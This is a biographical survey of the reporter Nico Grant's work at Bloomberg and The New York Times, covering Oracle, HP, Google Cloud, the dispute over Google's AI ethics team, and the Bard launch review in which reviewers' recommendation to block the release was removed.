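# Nico Grant: career as a technology reporter at Bloomberg and The New York Times

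## Training and business technology reporting at Bloomberg, 2017 to 2022

Nico Grant is a former technology reporter who covered business software companies and then Google, first for Bloomberg News and from 2022 for The New York Times. He left the Times in April 2025 to "chase other dreams outside of journalism", he wrote in a social media post that Roush quoted in *NY Times biz reporter Grant departs* (2025).

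When the Times hired Grant, its technology editor, Pui-Wing Tam, sent out an announcement that is the main public source on his training. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, published it. Grant majored in media studies at Hunter College in New York and earned a master's degree in journalism at the City University of New York (CUNY), where several Times journalists taught him. One of them, the deputy business editor Mo Hadi, taught a class on covering companies, which Grant went on to do for his whole career. Hadi remembered a student who "understood why business reporting matters" and called him "a really good writer", though a welcome note would be unlikely to include criticism.

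It is less clear when he started at Bloomberg. Slight evidence places him there in June 2017, but no byline from that date is confirmed. His earliest confirmed byline is from 24 April 2019, on an article about Microsoft's profits that he wrote with his colleague Dina Bass. It appears in the list of his work kept by Fortune, a business magazine that reprints only some Bloomberg articles, so he had probably been writing for Bloomberg for a while by then.

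### How a beat reporter works

A beat is the company or subject that a reporter covers continuously. Much of the work is scheduled, because listed companies publish their results every three months and the reporter has to find the news in them within minutes. The rest is less predictable and includes takeovers, lawsuits, departing executives and unhappy staff. A reporter who stays on one beat for years gets to know people inside the company, some of whom will give the reporter information.

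Those people can often lose their jobs for talking, which is why so many articles about technology companies rely on unnamed sources. The reporter knows who the sources are but agrees not to name them. Articles usually describe them with a stock phrase like "people familiar with the matter", which could mean a board member, a banker or a junior engineer. It helps if the reporter adds how many people spoke and why they wanted to stay unnamed, as Grant did in several of the articles below.

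Leaked documents are easier to check. An internal email or memo contains the exact words, and the reporter can ask a second person or the company whether it is genuine. Their weakness is that the leaker chooses which ones to share. With either kind of material, the reporter normally asks the company for comment before publication and prints the answer.

### Oracle, HP and other business suppliers

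Grant's first beat was enterprise technology, meaning software, hardware and services for businesses. According to Tam, the companies he covered included Oracle, which makes databases; Dell and HP, which make computers; and Salesforce, which makes software for keeping track of customers. These companies rarely make popular headlines, but their investors follow them closely, and Tam wrote that the beat had turned Grant into a "speed reader" of financial reports and balance sheets.

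The list at Fortune includes two examples from 2019. In September, Grant reported that shares in Slack, the maker of a workplace messaging service, had fallen 15% because the company forecast slower sales growth in the second half of the year. In October, he reported that HP would cut up to 9,000 jobs while its new chief executive tried to restructure the printing business.

A month later HP became a takeover target. Chan and Grant covered the first news on 6 November in *Xerox Is Considering a Bid for HP That Would Unite 2 Faded Tech Stars* (2019). The Wall Street Journal had broken the story, and they credited it throughout. They added mostly financial context. HP was worth $27 billion, several times as much as Xerox, and it was unclear how the smaller company would pay. HP's printing business was a major source of profit, but its sales were falling, and analysts at Sanford C. Bernstein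 had called it a "melting ice cube".

By 26 November the two companies were arguing in public letters, which Grant and Deveau quoted at length in *Xerox Gets Aggressive in Pursuing a Tie-Up With HP* (2019). Xerox had offered $22 a share, or more than $33 billion in cash and stock. The offer was about 11% above HP's share price of $19.73 that morning. HP's board had rejected it unanimously, partly because it thought the combined company would carry too much debt. Chan and Grant had raised the same question about financing three weeks earlier. Xerox replied that it would take its case directly to HP's shareholders.

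Regulatory filings showed that the investor Carl Icahn, who backed the deal, held 4.2% of HP. He also owned nearly 11% of Xerox, so one of the HP shareholders Xerox hoped to win over was already a large owner of the bidder. Reporting this did not require an unnamed source. Xerox later raised its offer to $35 billion, according to Fortune (2020), and dropped it at the end of March 2020 as the pandemic spread.

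Grant relied on sources to cover Oracle's leadership after its co-chief executive Mark Hurd went on medical leave in September 2019 and died the following month. In November, NDTV, an Indian broadcaster that also carries Bloomberg articles, published his report that Oracle would leave control with its chairman, Larry Ellison, and the remaining chief executive, Safra Catz, while it groomed an internal successor. He attributed this to people familiar with the matter. On 12 December he reported that Catz would stay on as sole chief executive, which fits what his sources had told him. He also covered public announcements, including Dell's that November that it wanted women to make up half of its workforce by 2030.

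Grant's best-documented article about Oracle's employees, *Some Oracle employees stop work in protest of Larry Ellison's pro-Trump politics*, is from 20 February 2020, the day after Ellison held a fundraiser for President Donald Trump. Grant reported that about 300 employees had walked out or stopped work at noon. That number came from one person, who asked him to withhold their name "for fear of retribution". Even if that figure is right, about one in 450 of Oracle's 136,000 employees took part. A petition against the fundraiser had more than 8,000 signatures, but Grant pointed out that anyone could sign it, employee or not.

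Grant's details about employees' fear are more telling than the number of protesters. Some employees took a day of holiday to protest because they had asked human resources whether it would target participants and had received no answer. Others gave money to charities instead of leaving their desks. Some who tried to open the organisers' website from a work computer saw a warning that Oracle would log their access. Grant quoted the warning and then Oracle's explanation that its security software had blocked the site by mistake and that the company had corrected the error once employees reported it. He didn't judge between the two, which seems right, since nothing in the article could settle whether the block was deliberate.

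### Google's two businesses

Grant's last Oracle article in Fortune's later list is dated 11 December 2020 and covers the company's move to Texas. Four days later he was reporting on a Gmail outage. Tam dated the change of beat to early 2021, and from then on Grant wrote about Google and Alphabet, the parent company of Google, YouTube and the self-driving car company Waymo. He covered the upheaval among Google's AI ethics researchers. He also continued some of his old beat, because Google was trying to become an enterprise company too.

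Google makes most of its money from advertising, which it sells largely through an automated system. A florist who wants to appear next to searches for roses opens an account, sets a budget and enters a bid. An auction picks the ads for each search, and the florist typically pays when somebody clicks. Large advertisers have account managers, but the system can run without them.

Cloud computing means renting out computing power and storage from a provider's own data centres, and it is sold quite differently. A bank that wants to move its records to Google's machines will negotiate for months. It needs engineers to help, assurances that will satisfy its regulators, and someone to call when the service fails. Google has to pay for the buildings, equipment and sales staff well before most of the revenue arrives. The salespeople work on commission, and they are expensive enough that Google set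 a new limit on what they could earn from large customers, as McLaughlin reported in *Google Cloud Caps Sales Commissions as Losses Mount*. Google's cloud business had lost $5.6 billion in 2020.

Google was also late to the cloud business. Amazon launched its cloud service in 2006, Microsoft followed in 2010, and Google's infrastructure cloud came in 2013, according to Uptime Institute's *Is Google a credible enterprise cloud?* (2022). The institute, which advises data centre operators, described Google as primarily a consumer business at first, which expected users to solve problems themselves using manuals and support pages. That approach suits people with free email accounts much better than it suits business customers such as banks.

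### The Kurian profile

Google chose Thomas Kurian, who had spent 22 years at Oracle, a company Grant used to cover, to change this. A profile of Kurian appeared on 27 July 2021 under Grant's byline alone. The Star's reprint, *Inside Google's quest to become a cloud-computing giant* (2021), opens in November 2018 with a question-and-answer session for employees worried about their next boss. Kurian had struggled to bring Oracle into cloud computing, and the staff were "baffled" by the choice.

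Sukheja summarised the rest in *How Kerala born Thomas Kurian turned around Google's cloud-computing ambitions* (2021). Before Kurian, Google had treated the cloud as an engineering problem and trusted good technology to win customers. Kurian instead spent heavily on sales staff. Salespeople at enterprise companies like the German software maker SAP earned about $300,000, and Google offered double. So many left SAP that its co-founder Hasso Plattner yelled at executives about it in a meeting. Kurian also began selling products in packages, a standard enterprise tactic, and personally managed new procedures that let banks store data with Google while obeying their regulators. The division had grown to about 37,000 people, and it kept hiring during the pandemic while most of Google could not.

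Kurian told Grant in an interview for the piece that he had adapted his leadership style to Google. He had said something similar to Fortune (2019) in his first months in the job, when he played down the idea that he would bring over Oracle's aggressive sales tactics, saying that he had worked on products there, "not necessarily on the go-to-market side". The salaries and the packages suggest that he still adopted many of the usual practices of enterprise software companies.

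Sukheja's summary gives the division's second-quarter revenue as $4.35 billion, up about 45%. That figure was most likely a forecast, because Alphabet did not publish its results until later that day. The actual revenue was $4.63 billion.

The profile mentioned talk that Kurian might one day run all of Google, but it left open whether the division could make a profit or overtake Amazon and Microsoft. Google Cloud has since become profitable. It earned $8.8 billion in operating income in the second quarter of 2026 and brought in about 21% of Alphabet's revenue, according to Moyo (2026), in *Google Cloud tops $24.8bn as AI drives growth*. Kurian still runs it. In the third quarter its sales reached $30.7 billion, up 103% on the year before, as Haranas reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (2026).

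### Third place, and the Mandiant purchase

On 2 February 2022, Bloomberg published a comparison of Google's cloud with Amazon's and Microsoft's. The subject was part of Grant's beat, but other outlets' accounts of the article do not name its writer, so his authorship is unconfirmed. Alphabet had just reported its results for the last quarter of 2021. Google's cloud business lost $890 million on sales of $5.5 billion, while advertising sales were $61.2 billion, according to The Hustle (2022), a business newsletter. That is a loss of about 16 cents on every dollar of cloud revenue.

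According to SiliconANGLE (2022), Corey Quinn of the cloud consultancy Duckbill Group told Bloomberg that Amazon and Google were "neck and neck" on reliability, while Microsoft trailed because of past disruptions. Microsoft replied that its reliability was "industry-leading". Quinn's view is one expert's opinion, but if it is roughly correct, Microsoft was outselling Google with a less reliable product. That suggests technology was not Google's problem, and it gives some support to Kurian's bet on salespeople.

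Five weeks later, on 8 March, Grant reported Google's plan to buy Mandiant in *Google to buy cybersecurity firm Mandiant for $5.4 billion* (2022), with help from Bass and Michelle F. Davis. Mandiant's main business was finding out how hackers had broken into a company's network and helping to remove them. It had more than 600 consultants and 300 intelligence analysts. Google already had a security product called Chronicle and had bought another security company, Siemplify, in January for a reported $500 million. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Bloomberg that Mandiant would add research and detection abilities that Chronicle did not have on its own.

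Writing about the Mandiant purchase, Grant reported that Google held 10% of the cloud infrastructure market, behind Amazon with 33% and Microsoft with 21%, even though Google's cloud sales had grown 47% in 2021. He explained that Google cared so much about its third-place business because it wanted to depend less on advertising, the source of most of its revenue and profit. At $23 a share in cash, Mandiant was Google's second-largest acquisition up to then, after Motorola Mobility in 2012. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, calculated that Google generated more spare cash in a single month than the purchase cost.

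The article relies on unnamed sources only for its account of Microsoft's interest in Mandiant. Two people, who asked for anonymity because the negotiations were private, told Bloomberg that Microsoft had also been interested in Mandiant but had pulled out of talks more than a week earlier. This helps explain why Mandiant's shares fell more than 2% on the day of the announcement, as investors had been hoping for a bidding war.

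Grant thought regulators might be Google's biggest obstacle to completing the deal. They had held up its purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, for more than 14 months, and several antitrust investigations of the company were under way. Google's security chief, Phil Venables, dismissed the worry and argued that the deal would increase competition. Google completed the deal that September, about six months after announcing it.

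## Reporting on Google's AI researchers for Bloomberg, 2021 to 2022

Grant began covering AI at Google in February 2021, 21 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The story began as a workplace dispute, and Grant mostly covered it as one, reporting who had lost a job, who had complained, and what managers did about it. The research behind the dispute was about large language models, the technology ChatGPT runs on, which learn to predict and produce language from huge amounts of text.

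### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Google's Ethical AI team studied the harm that AI products can do, especially to minorities. Margaret Mitchell, who had come from Microsoft, founded the team in 2017, and Timnit Gebru joined her as co-lead in September 2018. Gebru was already well known for research showing that some facial recognition products worked poorly for darker-skinned people.

In 2020 they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" with other Google researchers and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The title compares a language model to a parrot that strings likely words together without knowing what they mean. The paper surveyed the risks of large language models, starting with their training text. Developers wanted more and more text, and much of it came from parts of the internet, such as Reddit, where prejudice is common.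 A model learns by imitating its training text, so it is liable to repeat the prejudice. Schwab (2021) noted in *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* that the paper also raised concerns about the carbon emissions from so much computing. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because its own language model, BERT, powered many US search results. The paper mentioned BERT throughout.

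In late November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told Gebru in a video meeting to retract the paper, which they had already submitted to a conference, or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru refused by email to retract it, listed conditions, and wrote that if Google could not meet them she would find a suitable last day. On 2 December one of Gebru's staff texted her that Kacholia had accepted her resignation. Gebru says she never offered one and that Google fired her, while Google maintains that she resigned.

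Gebru's email helps explain why she and Google never agreed on how she left. She had said she might leave, but only conditionally and without a date. Google made her exit immediate, which is hard to call an ordinary resignation. Grant and his co-authors called it a "dismissal" in their own voice but also printed Google's version.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, defended the decision in a memo he shared on Twitter. He wrote that the paper ignored too much relevant work, such as efforts to reduce bias in language models, and that the authors had not given Google the usual time to review it. Several researchers replied that Google enforced that requirement unevenly. Close to 6,000 people, including 2,700 Google employees, signed an open letter supporting Gebru, according to Fortune (2021).

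Josh Eidelson and Mark Bergen covered this story for Bloomberg before Grant did. Bergen was an established Google reporter, and the two had written about the company's conflicts with its employees since at least 2019. Eidelson and Bergen (2020) reported in December that Google's AI researchers wanted the company to offer Gebru a more senior job, and wanted apologies from Kacholia and Dean. When Grant joined the story, his regular partner was Dina Bass, his co-author on the 2019 Microsoft article.

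### A new boss, an apology and a resignation

Grant's earliest confirmed article on the dispute, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021), is from 18 February 2021. It reported that Google was putting its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, a Black vice president of engineering who would report to Dean. Croak had moderated a tense meeting between managers and researchers the previous December. A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg which teams Croak would oversee and that Kacholia would no longer manage them.

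Bloomberg says it was first to report the changes, but its lead must have been short, since Croak announced her appointment in a YouTube video that same Thursday. In the video she described a field in conflict over its principles and asked, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" Some members of the Ethical AI team felt blindsided by her appointment, according to a Bloomberg article that The National reprinted.

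The next day Bass and Grant reported on an email to staff from Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, in an article that NDTV carried. Axios had reported the news first, but Bloomberg had reviewed a copy of the email. Google would partly base executives' evaluations on diversity goals, double the human resources staff working on retention, and simplify its approval process for research papers. The email included an apology from Dean, who wrote that Google should have handled the situation "with more sensitivity". Google declined to comment.

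Bass and Grant pointed out that Dean had not apologised to Gebru directly or addressed whether the ethics team could criticise technology that Google used in its own products. The second omission seems more important, since the dispute had started over that question. One of NDTV's two headlines for the story had Dean apologising "For Firing Black Woman Employee", though he had not written that and Google did not accept that it had fired her. Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her for asking for things and then decided that it should probably do some of them, The Hill reported in *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher*.

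Google fired Mitchell on the day of the apology, after locking her out of its systems for five weeks. Kahn (2021) reports in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that she had used automated software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google said she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data. A person familiar with the matter later told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been sending old emails between her and Gebru about discrimination to personal accounts. The two accounts could describe the same files. Grant's part in Bloomberg's article on the firing is unconfirmed.

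On 6 April Samy Bengio resigned. He had managed both women, who considered him an ally. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) reported his resignation in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*, based on his farewell email, which Bloomberg had obtained. Reuters credited Bloomberg with the earlier report in *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings* and said Google had confirmed that the email was genuine.

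Grant and his co-authors noted that the email did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute, though the headline makes Bengio's departure look like a protest. They also reported that the February reorganisation had cut his responsibilities, which would give him a more ordinary reason to leave. By early May he had a job at Apple, according to Android Central's *Ex-Google AI manager heads to Apple after Timnit Gebru controversy*.

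### The investigation of April 2021

Later that month, Bloomberg published Grant's most substantial work on the subject, *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. NDTV, which dates its reprint 22 April, credits the article to Grant, Bass and Eidelson, in that order. The article traced the team's troubles to at least two years before the argument over the paper. The reporters drew on more than a dozen current and former employees and academics. Gebru, Mitchell and Bender spoke on the record, as did Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team. Dean declined an interview through a spokesman, and Bengio did not respond.

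Most of the article is based on what these people remembered. Documents support a smaller part, and Google or its sister company Waymo confirmed some of the rest in their replies.

The most serious allegation was against a male researcher in Dean's division. In autumn 2018, Gebru and a colleague, Katherine Heller, told their managers that people at another institution had accused him of sexual harassment. Four people described this to Bloomberg, which did not name the man because his accusers feared retribution. Gebru and Mitchell also told Dean about the accusations over lunch. People familiar with the conversation said Dean was sceptical but promised to look into it. About a month later, according to several people, he put the man in charge of a significant new research project. Dean fired the man in July 2019 for "leadership issues". The man then threatened to sue, and Google's lawyers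 suggested that the women who had reported him hire their own lawyers.

Google replied that it began investigating as soon as it received reports about the man's conduct at the other institution. It said he left a month after it received allegations about his behaviour at Google, before it had finished investigating those. A spokesman called many of the accounts "inaccurate" but did not specify which ones in the published statement. The article includes no specific reply from Google about the promotion, which is the damaging part. Several people described the promotion, which makes it fairly credible, but the account of what Dean knew at the time relies on memories of a lunch, and the reporters cited no document for the promotion.

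Mitchell's complaint about human resources is harder to assess, and may well remain so, because the only evidence is her memory and Google's search of its records. She said a representative told her she was unlikable, aggressive and self-promotional, based on feedback from colleagues. Google said it found no evidence that anyone in the department used those words.

There was much less disagreement about Waymo. In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to use a dataset Waymo had already made public to test whether its technology detected pedestrians equally well whatever their skin tone. She was also interested in people who use wheelchairs or canes. Gebru and five others described the project to Bloomberg. Waymo's staff asked why the researchers were interested in skin colour and what they planned to do with the results, and meetings dragged on for months before the work could start.

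A Waymo spokeswoman confirmed that Google's lawyers had asked the researchers to talk to Waymo first. She said the company wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate", and that it used a range of sensors and methods to reduce bias. The two sides disagreed about the motive for the request. Gebru's departure interrupted the study, but Waymo said the work had since gone ahead. Waymo kept the right to decide whether the researchers could publish it.

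Bloomberg's best-documented finding came from internal poll data it saw, in which Google employees rated their managers. Dean's approval on diversity and inclusion had fallen from 89% to 62% in a year. Gebru's exit is the obvious explanation, though the data don't show the cause.

The reporters also gave Dean's side, though without an interview. He and his wife had donated $4 million to Howard University, a historically Black institution. Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist who had known him for 30 years, called him "a good human being". Dean had also helped Gebru win a promotion in spring 2020. Gebru recalled that his one suggestion for improvement was to help colleagues who were building large language models follow Google's AI principles. Taking that advice led to the paper over which she lost her job.

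When the Times hired Grant, its technology editor credited him with breaking news about discrimination and sexual harassment allegations in Google's research division, according to Talking Biz News. She was almost certainly referring to this investigation.

### Other reporting on Google's workplace

In July 2021 Bloomberg reported that Google had hired more Black employees than ever but was also losing more of them. Our Weekly (2021) summarised the article without naming its writer, so Grant's authorship is unconfirmed. The figures came from Google's diversity report. Black employees made up 8.8% of US hires, up from 5.5% a year earlier. Google measures departures with an index that has a baseline of 100, and for Black women it rose from 110 to 146, according to Reuters (2021). This put at risk Google's pledge to double its Black workforce by 2025. A year later, Google's *Focused on progress*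 (2022) reported that Black employees in the US were, for the first time, leaving at about the same rate as everyone else.

The Times also credited Grant with writing about the mental health toll of working at Google. This probably refers to Bloomberg Law's *Google Team Keeping Services Online Suffers Mental Health Crisis* (2022), published on 20 January. It opens with a memo by an engineer, Chewy Shaw, who told colleagues that his managers' treatment had made him depressed and suicidal. Bloomberg also reviewed notes from a meeting where other employees described bad days on the team as "toxic" and "exhausting", according to HCAMag's *Is Google doing enough to address workers' complaints about 'toxic' culture?*. Human resources concluded that a manager's remarks about one employee's age were inappropriate but broke no policy, and Google later promoted the manager. Google said that a safe,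 inclusive workplace was a top priority, according to a personal reading log by Hasnain (2022).

The same month, Grant and Bergen reported that Google was giving expensive instant Covid tests to full-time employees working from home, while contract workers who still came into the office waited longer for results. They also wrote together about the US Justice Department's investigation of Google's advertising business and the risk that Russia would ban YouTube.

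AI was still a small part of Grant's beat. Of the ten Google articles from 2021 and 2022 in NDTV's list, three are about the AI researchers, all published within nine weeks. In Fortune's list, two of the fourteen articles are about the researchers. Neither list is complete, but most of the articles in both cover other subjects, such as privacy, antitrust and Covid tests.

### What became of the ethics group

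In May 2021 Croak promised to double Google's AI ethics research staff to 200, which implies that she had about 100 researchers. A month earlier Google had told Bloomberg that "hundreds of people" worked on responsible AI, but that number presumably included other departments. A year after Croak's promise, Google would not give a timeline or any figures, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light on details*. Croak said her teams were still growing. Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", but she had left in February 2022, with the engineer Dylan Baker, to join a research institute Gebru had founded.

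Hanna also found the process for approving papers as arduous and arbitrary as before, and Google declined to say whether it had changed the process. Dean stayed at Google for another five years. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that in August 2026 he gave up his post as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI division, to found a startup with three colleagues.

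Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's division, thought Google was heading in the right direction on ethics. But he told Tech Brew that teams outside research, such as Search and Ads, did not have to ask his division for a review, so the division's researchers had to persuade those teams that ethics would improve their products. His comments appeared in June 2022, just after he announced that Google had put him on paid leave. Grant covered the case for the Times soon afterwards.

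## The New York Times and the chatbot race, 2022 to 2023

Grant moved to The New York Times in spring 2022 to cover Google and Alphabet from San Francisco. An undated hiring announcement at Talking Biz News said he would start the following month and mentioned a book due out in May. He was still writing for Bloomberg on 8 March, so he probably joined the Times between then and May. According to his Times biography, he spent five years at Bloomberg, which is consistent with the limited evidence that he started there in 2017.

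The Times hired Tripp Mickle from The Wall Street Journal at the same time, to cover Apple. The chatbot race involved too many companies for a reporter assigned to one or two, so Grant worked on it with others, mainly Cade Metz and Karen Weise, whose biographies appear in a repost of an article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2024). Grant covered Google. Metz covered AI, robotics and driverless cars, and had written a book about how AI came to Google and Facebook. Weise reported from Seattle on Amazon and on Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI.

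### Google before ChatGPT

In his first months at the Times, Grant covered AI as one of several subjects on the Google beat. In August 2022 he wrote about "YouTube automation", which, despite its name, usually means paying freelancers to make videos. The article, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Striking it rich on YouTube is not as easy* (2022), opens with Scott Mitchell, who had spent about $15,000 trying to build lucrative channels. Mitchell bought several courses that taught him little, and some of his freelancers stole content.

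On 5 November, three days before the US midterm elections, the Times reported on false election claims on YouTube. More than a dozen researchers told the paper that limited access to data hampered them, according to WRAL's *YouTube May Have Misinformation Blind Spots, Researchers Say*. They worried most about YouTube's very short videos and its Spanish-language videos. One research group had found dozens of short videos that repeated ballot-trafficking allegations without a warning label, as it described in ISD's *Non-profit researchers pick up social media platforms' slack ahead of Election Day* (2022).

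The main AI story of those months, in June 2022, concerned LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), an internal Google chatbot. Blake Lemoine, the engineer in Croak's division, believed that it was conscious and had a soul. He told executives that it was like a child of seven or eight, and he wanted Google to ask for its consent before experimenting on it. Google put him on leave, saying he had broken its confidentiality policy. Lemoine told the Times, according to the reprint in Deccan Herald, that human resources had discriminated against his religious beliefs and repeatedly questioned his sanity. Google said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed his claims and found the evidence did not support them.

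The Washington Post had broken the news of the suspension, and the Times covered it mostly as another personnel dispute in Google's research division. With hindsight, the more important fact was that Google had a chatbot good enough to convince one of its engineers and had not released it. Pichai made much the same point in an interview covered by The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), citing the Lemoine affair as evidence of how advanced LaMDA already was. He said Google had held LaMDA back because its answers were not yet safe or reliable enough.

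The available copies of these three articles have no byline. Grant probably worked on them, since they all fall within his beat, but his authorship is unconfirmed. Writing under his own name that December, he rejected Lemoine's claim: "This was not true."

### The "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 21 December, Grant and Metz (2022) reported in *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* that Google's management had responded with a "code red", which they compared to pulling the fire alarm.

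Citing a memo and an audio recording they had obtained, they reported that Pichai had joined a series of meetings on AI strategy and upended the work of many groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference expected in May. It had also told employees to build tools that create images, like OpenAI's DALL-E.

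Google's researchers had invented the design underlying ChatGPT, and its LaMDA model could rival ChatGPT, but chatbots posed a problem for Google's business. Digital advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue in 2021, and search ads depend on clicks. A page of links gives people many things to click on, including ads, while a chatbot's short answer gives them less reason to click on anything. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told Grant and Metz that people who get a perfect answer to every query "won't click on any ads".

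Awadallah ran a startup building similar search technology, and Sridhar Ramaswamy, another critic quoted in the article, ran a rival search engine. Both stood to gain if people thought Google was vulnerable. Margaret Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, expected Google to be conservative and avoid breaking a system that worked.

The early figures supported Mitchell's view. In *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*, Kahn (2023) reported that Google's share of the search market had risen slightly to 93.1% by July 2023, while Microsoft's Bing, which now had a chatbot, remained at 2.8%. But market share doesn't count people who ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine. In a survey Kahn cited, 60% of Americans aged 16 to 34 preferred asking ChatGPT. It was also unclear whether Google could earn as much from ads around AI answers as from ads around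 ordinary results.

Pichai disputed the phrase "code red" in March 2023, when Newton and Roose asked him about it on the Times' technology podcast (*Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, 2023). "I did not issue a code red," he said, though he accepted that other people at Google had probably sent emails saying there was one. He also said he was asking teams to move with urgency.

This denial is consistent with the December article, in which Grant and Metz attributed the declaration to "Google's management", but it contradicts Grant's next article on the subject, in January, in which he wrote that Pichai himself had declared the code red. Employees later told Bloomberg that senior leadership had decreed a code red by December, so the alarm seems well established, though it is not established who first used the words.

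The account that Pichai himself declared the code red persisted anyway. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own code red over Google's progress, Goldman (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* that Pichai had done the same three years earlier. Pichai has kept to his more cheerful account, telling a Salesforce conference in 2025 that ChatGPT's launch had excited him, contrary to what outsiders felt, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*.

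### The founders return

*Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Grant, 2023) appeared on January 20 under Grant's byline alone. Page and Brin, who founded Google, had given up their daily roles in 2019. Two people with knowledge of the meetings told Grant that Pichai had invited them back in December to review the company's AI plans, and that the founders had pitched ideas for putting chatbot features into search. Pichai broadly confirmed this on the podcast, saying that he had held a few meetings with the founders and that Brin had been spending time with Google's engineers.

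Grant had also reviewed a slide presentation outlining Google's plans to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features. The products included tools that write computer code and an app for viewing shoes in 3D.

In the slides, Google's priorities for the search demonstration were getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation. For other products, it would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them, according to the text in Deccan Herald. Google listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. Its spokeswoman, Lily Lin, said the company was testing its AI internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe".

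The Times also reported that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). When asked about it on the podcast, Pichai described the change as removing bottlenecks in a large company and said that Google's commitment to safety was "unwavering".

### The Bard risk review

Google announced Bard in February 2023 and opened it to some users on 21 March. In early April the Times published "In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution", which drew on 15 current and former employees and on internal documents from both companies. Communications Today carries the full text under the same title, without a byline. Grant and Weise are the most likely authors, because the article covers their two beats, but this is unconfirmed.

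Google's Responsible Innovation group, led by Jen Gennai, checked products against the company's AI principles. The group had already documented concerns that chatbots could give false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people harass others on a mass scale.

In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted their evaluation of Bard. They thought it was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process said Gennai then edited the document to remove the recommendation and play down the severity of the risks.

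In an email to the Times, Gennai said that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She gave a possible reason for removing the recommendation without denying that she had removed it. On the risks, she said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and had added harms rather than minimising them. Her account and the accusation could both be partly true, since she could have added risks while describing each one more mildly. Comparing the two versions of the document would settle this, but the Times quoted neither.

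Her first point is odd in another way. Calling a product an experiment might justify accepting more risk, but it is less obvious why that should stop the people who assess risk from giving their opinion on its release.

The article also reported that after ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of research and safety executives, and told them that Pichai was pushing hard to release AI products. The Times reviewed a recording in which Gennai described the meeting to her staff. She said Walker told the executives that this was the company's priority, asked for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." The recording is good evidence of what Gennai told her team, but it gives only her recollection of what Walker said. She also recalled that some executives had said they would maintain safety standards.

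Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates, and that responsible AI remained a top priority. Pichai's comments on the podcast a week before the article give some support to the first claim. He said Bard ran on one of Google's smaller models, and compared it to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars. He did not want to release a more capable model until the company could handle it, but he also said an upgrade was coming within days.

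The article had stronger written evidence about Microsoft. Sam Schillace, a technology executive at the company, had written in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about problems that could be fixed later. Ten months before Google's review, Microsoft ethicists and other employees had warned in documents that a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Five current and former employees said Microsoft did not consistently enforce its AI guidelines. The company also broke up one of its largest technology ethics teams in October 2022 and laid off the remaining members the following March, as the newsletter Platformer had first reported.

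Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that the company had made its chatbot more accurate by linking it to search results. Three people involved said ethics experts had been unable to find out what data OpenAI used. Crampton said "key people" had access to it. Both statements can be true if those experts were not among the key people.

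### Bloomberg's version

Bloomberg published its own investigation the same month, based on accounts from 18 current and former Google workers and on internal documents. Insurance Journal's reprint, *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), is dated 20 April. Bloomberg also reported that Gennai had overruled her reviewers, which makes the basic story more credible, although the two newsrooms may have spoken to some of the same people.

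Gennai defended herself more fully to Bloomberg, saying that the decision was not hers alone and that, after adding to the reviewers' list of risks, she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch. But if the Times' sources were right, the document no longer included the reviewers' recommendation by then. Neither article established whether the leaders knew that two reviewers had wanted to stop the release, which seems to me the most important gap in both accounts.

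Bloomberg reported much more about Bard's problems. In screenshots of an internal discussion, one employee called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February, nearly 7,000 people had viewed an internal message asking Google not to launch it. Bloomberg also reported that Gennai had told her team in December that a fairness score of 80 or 85% might be enough to release a product, but that child safety still required 100%. Some employees, however, thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

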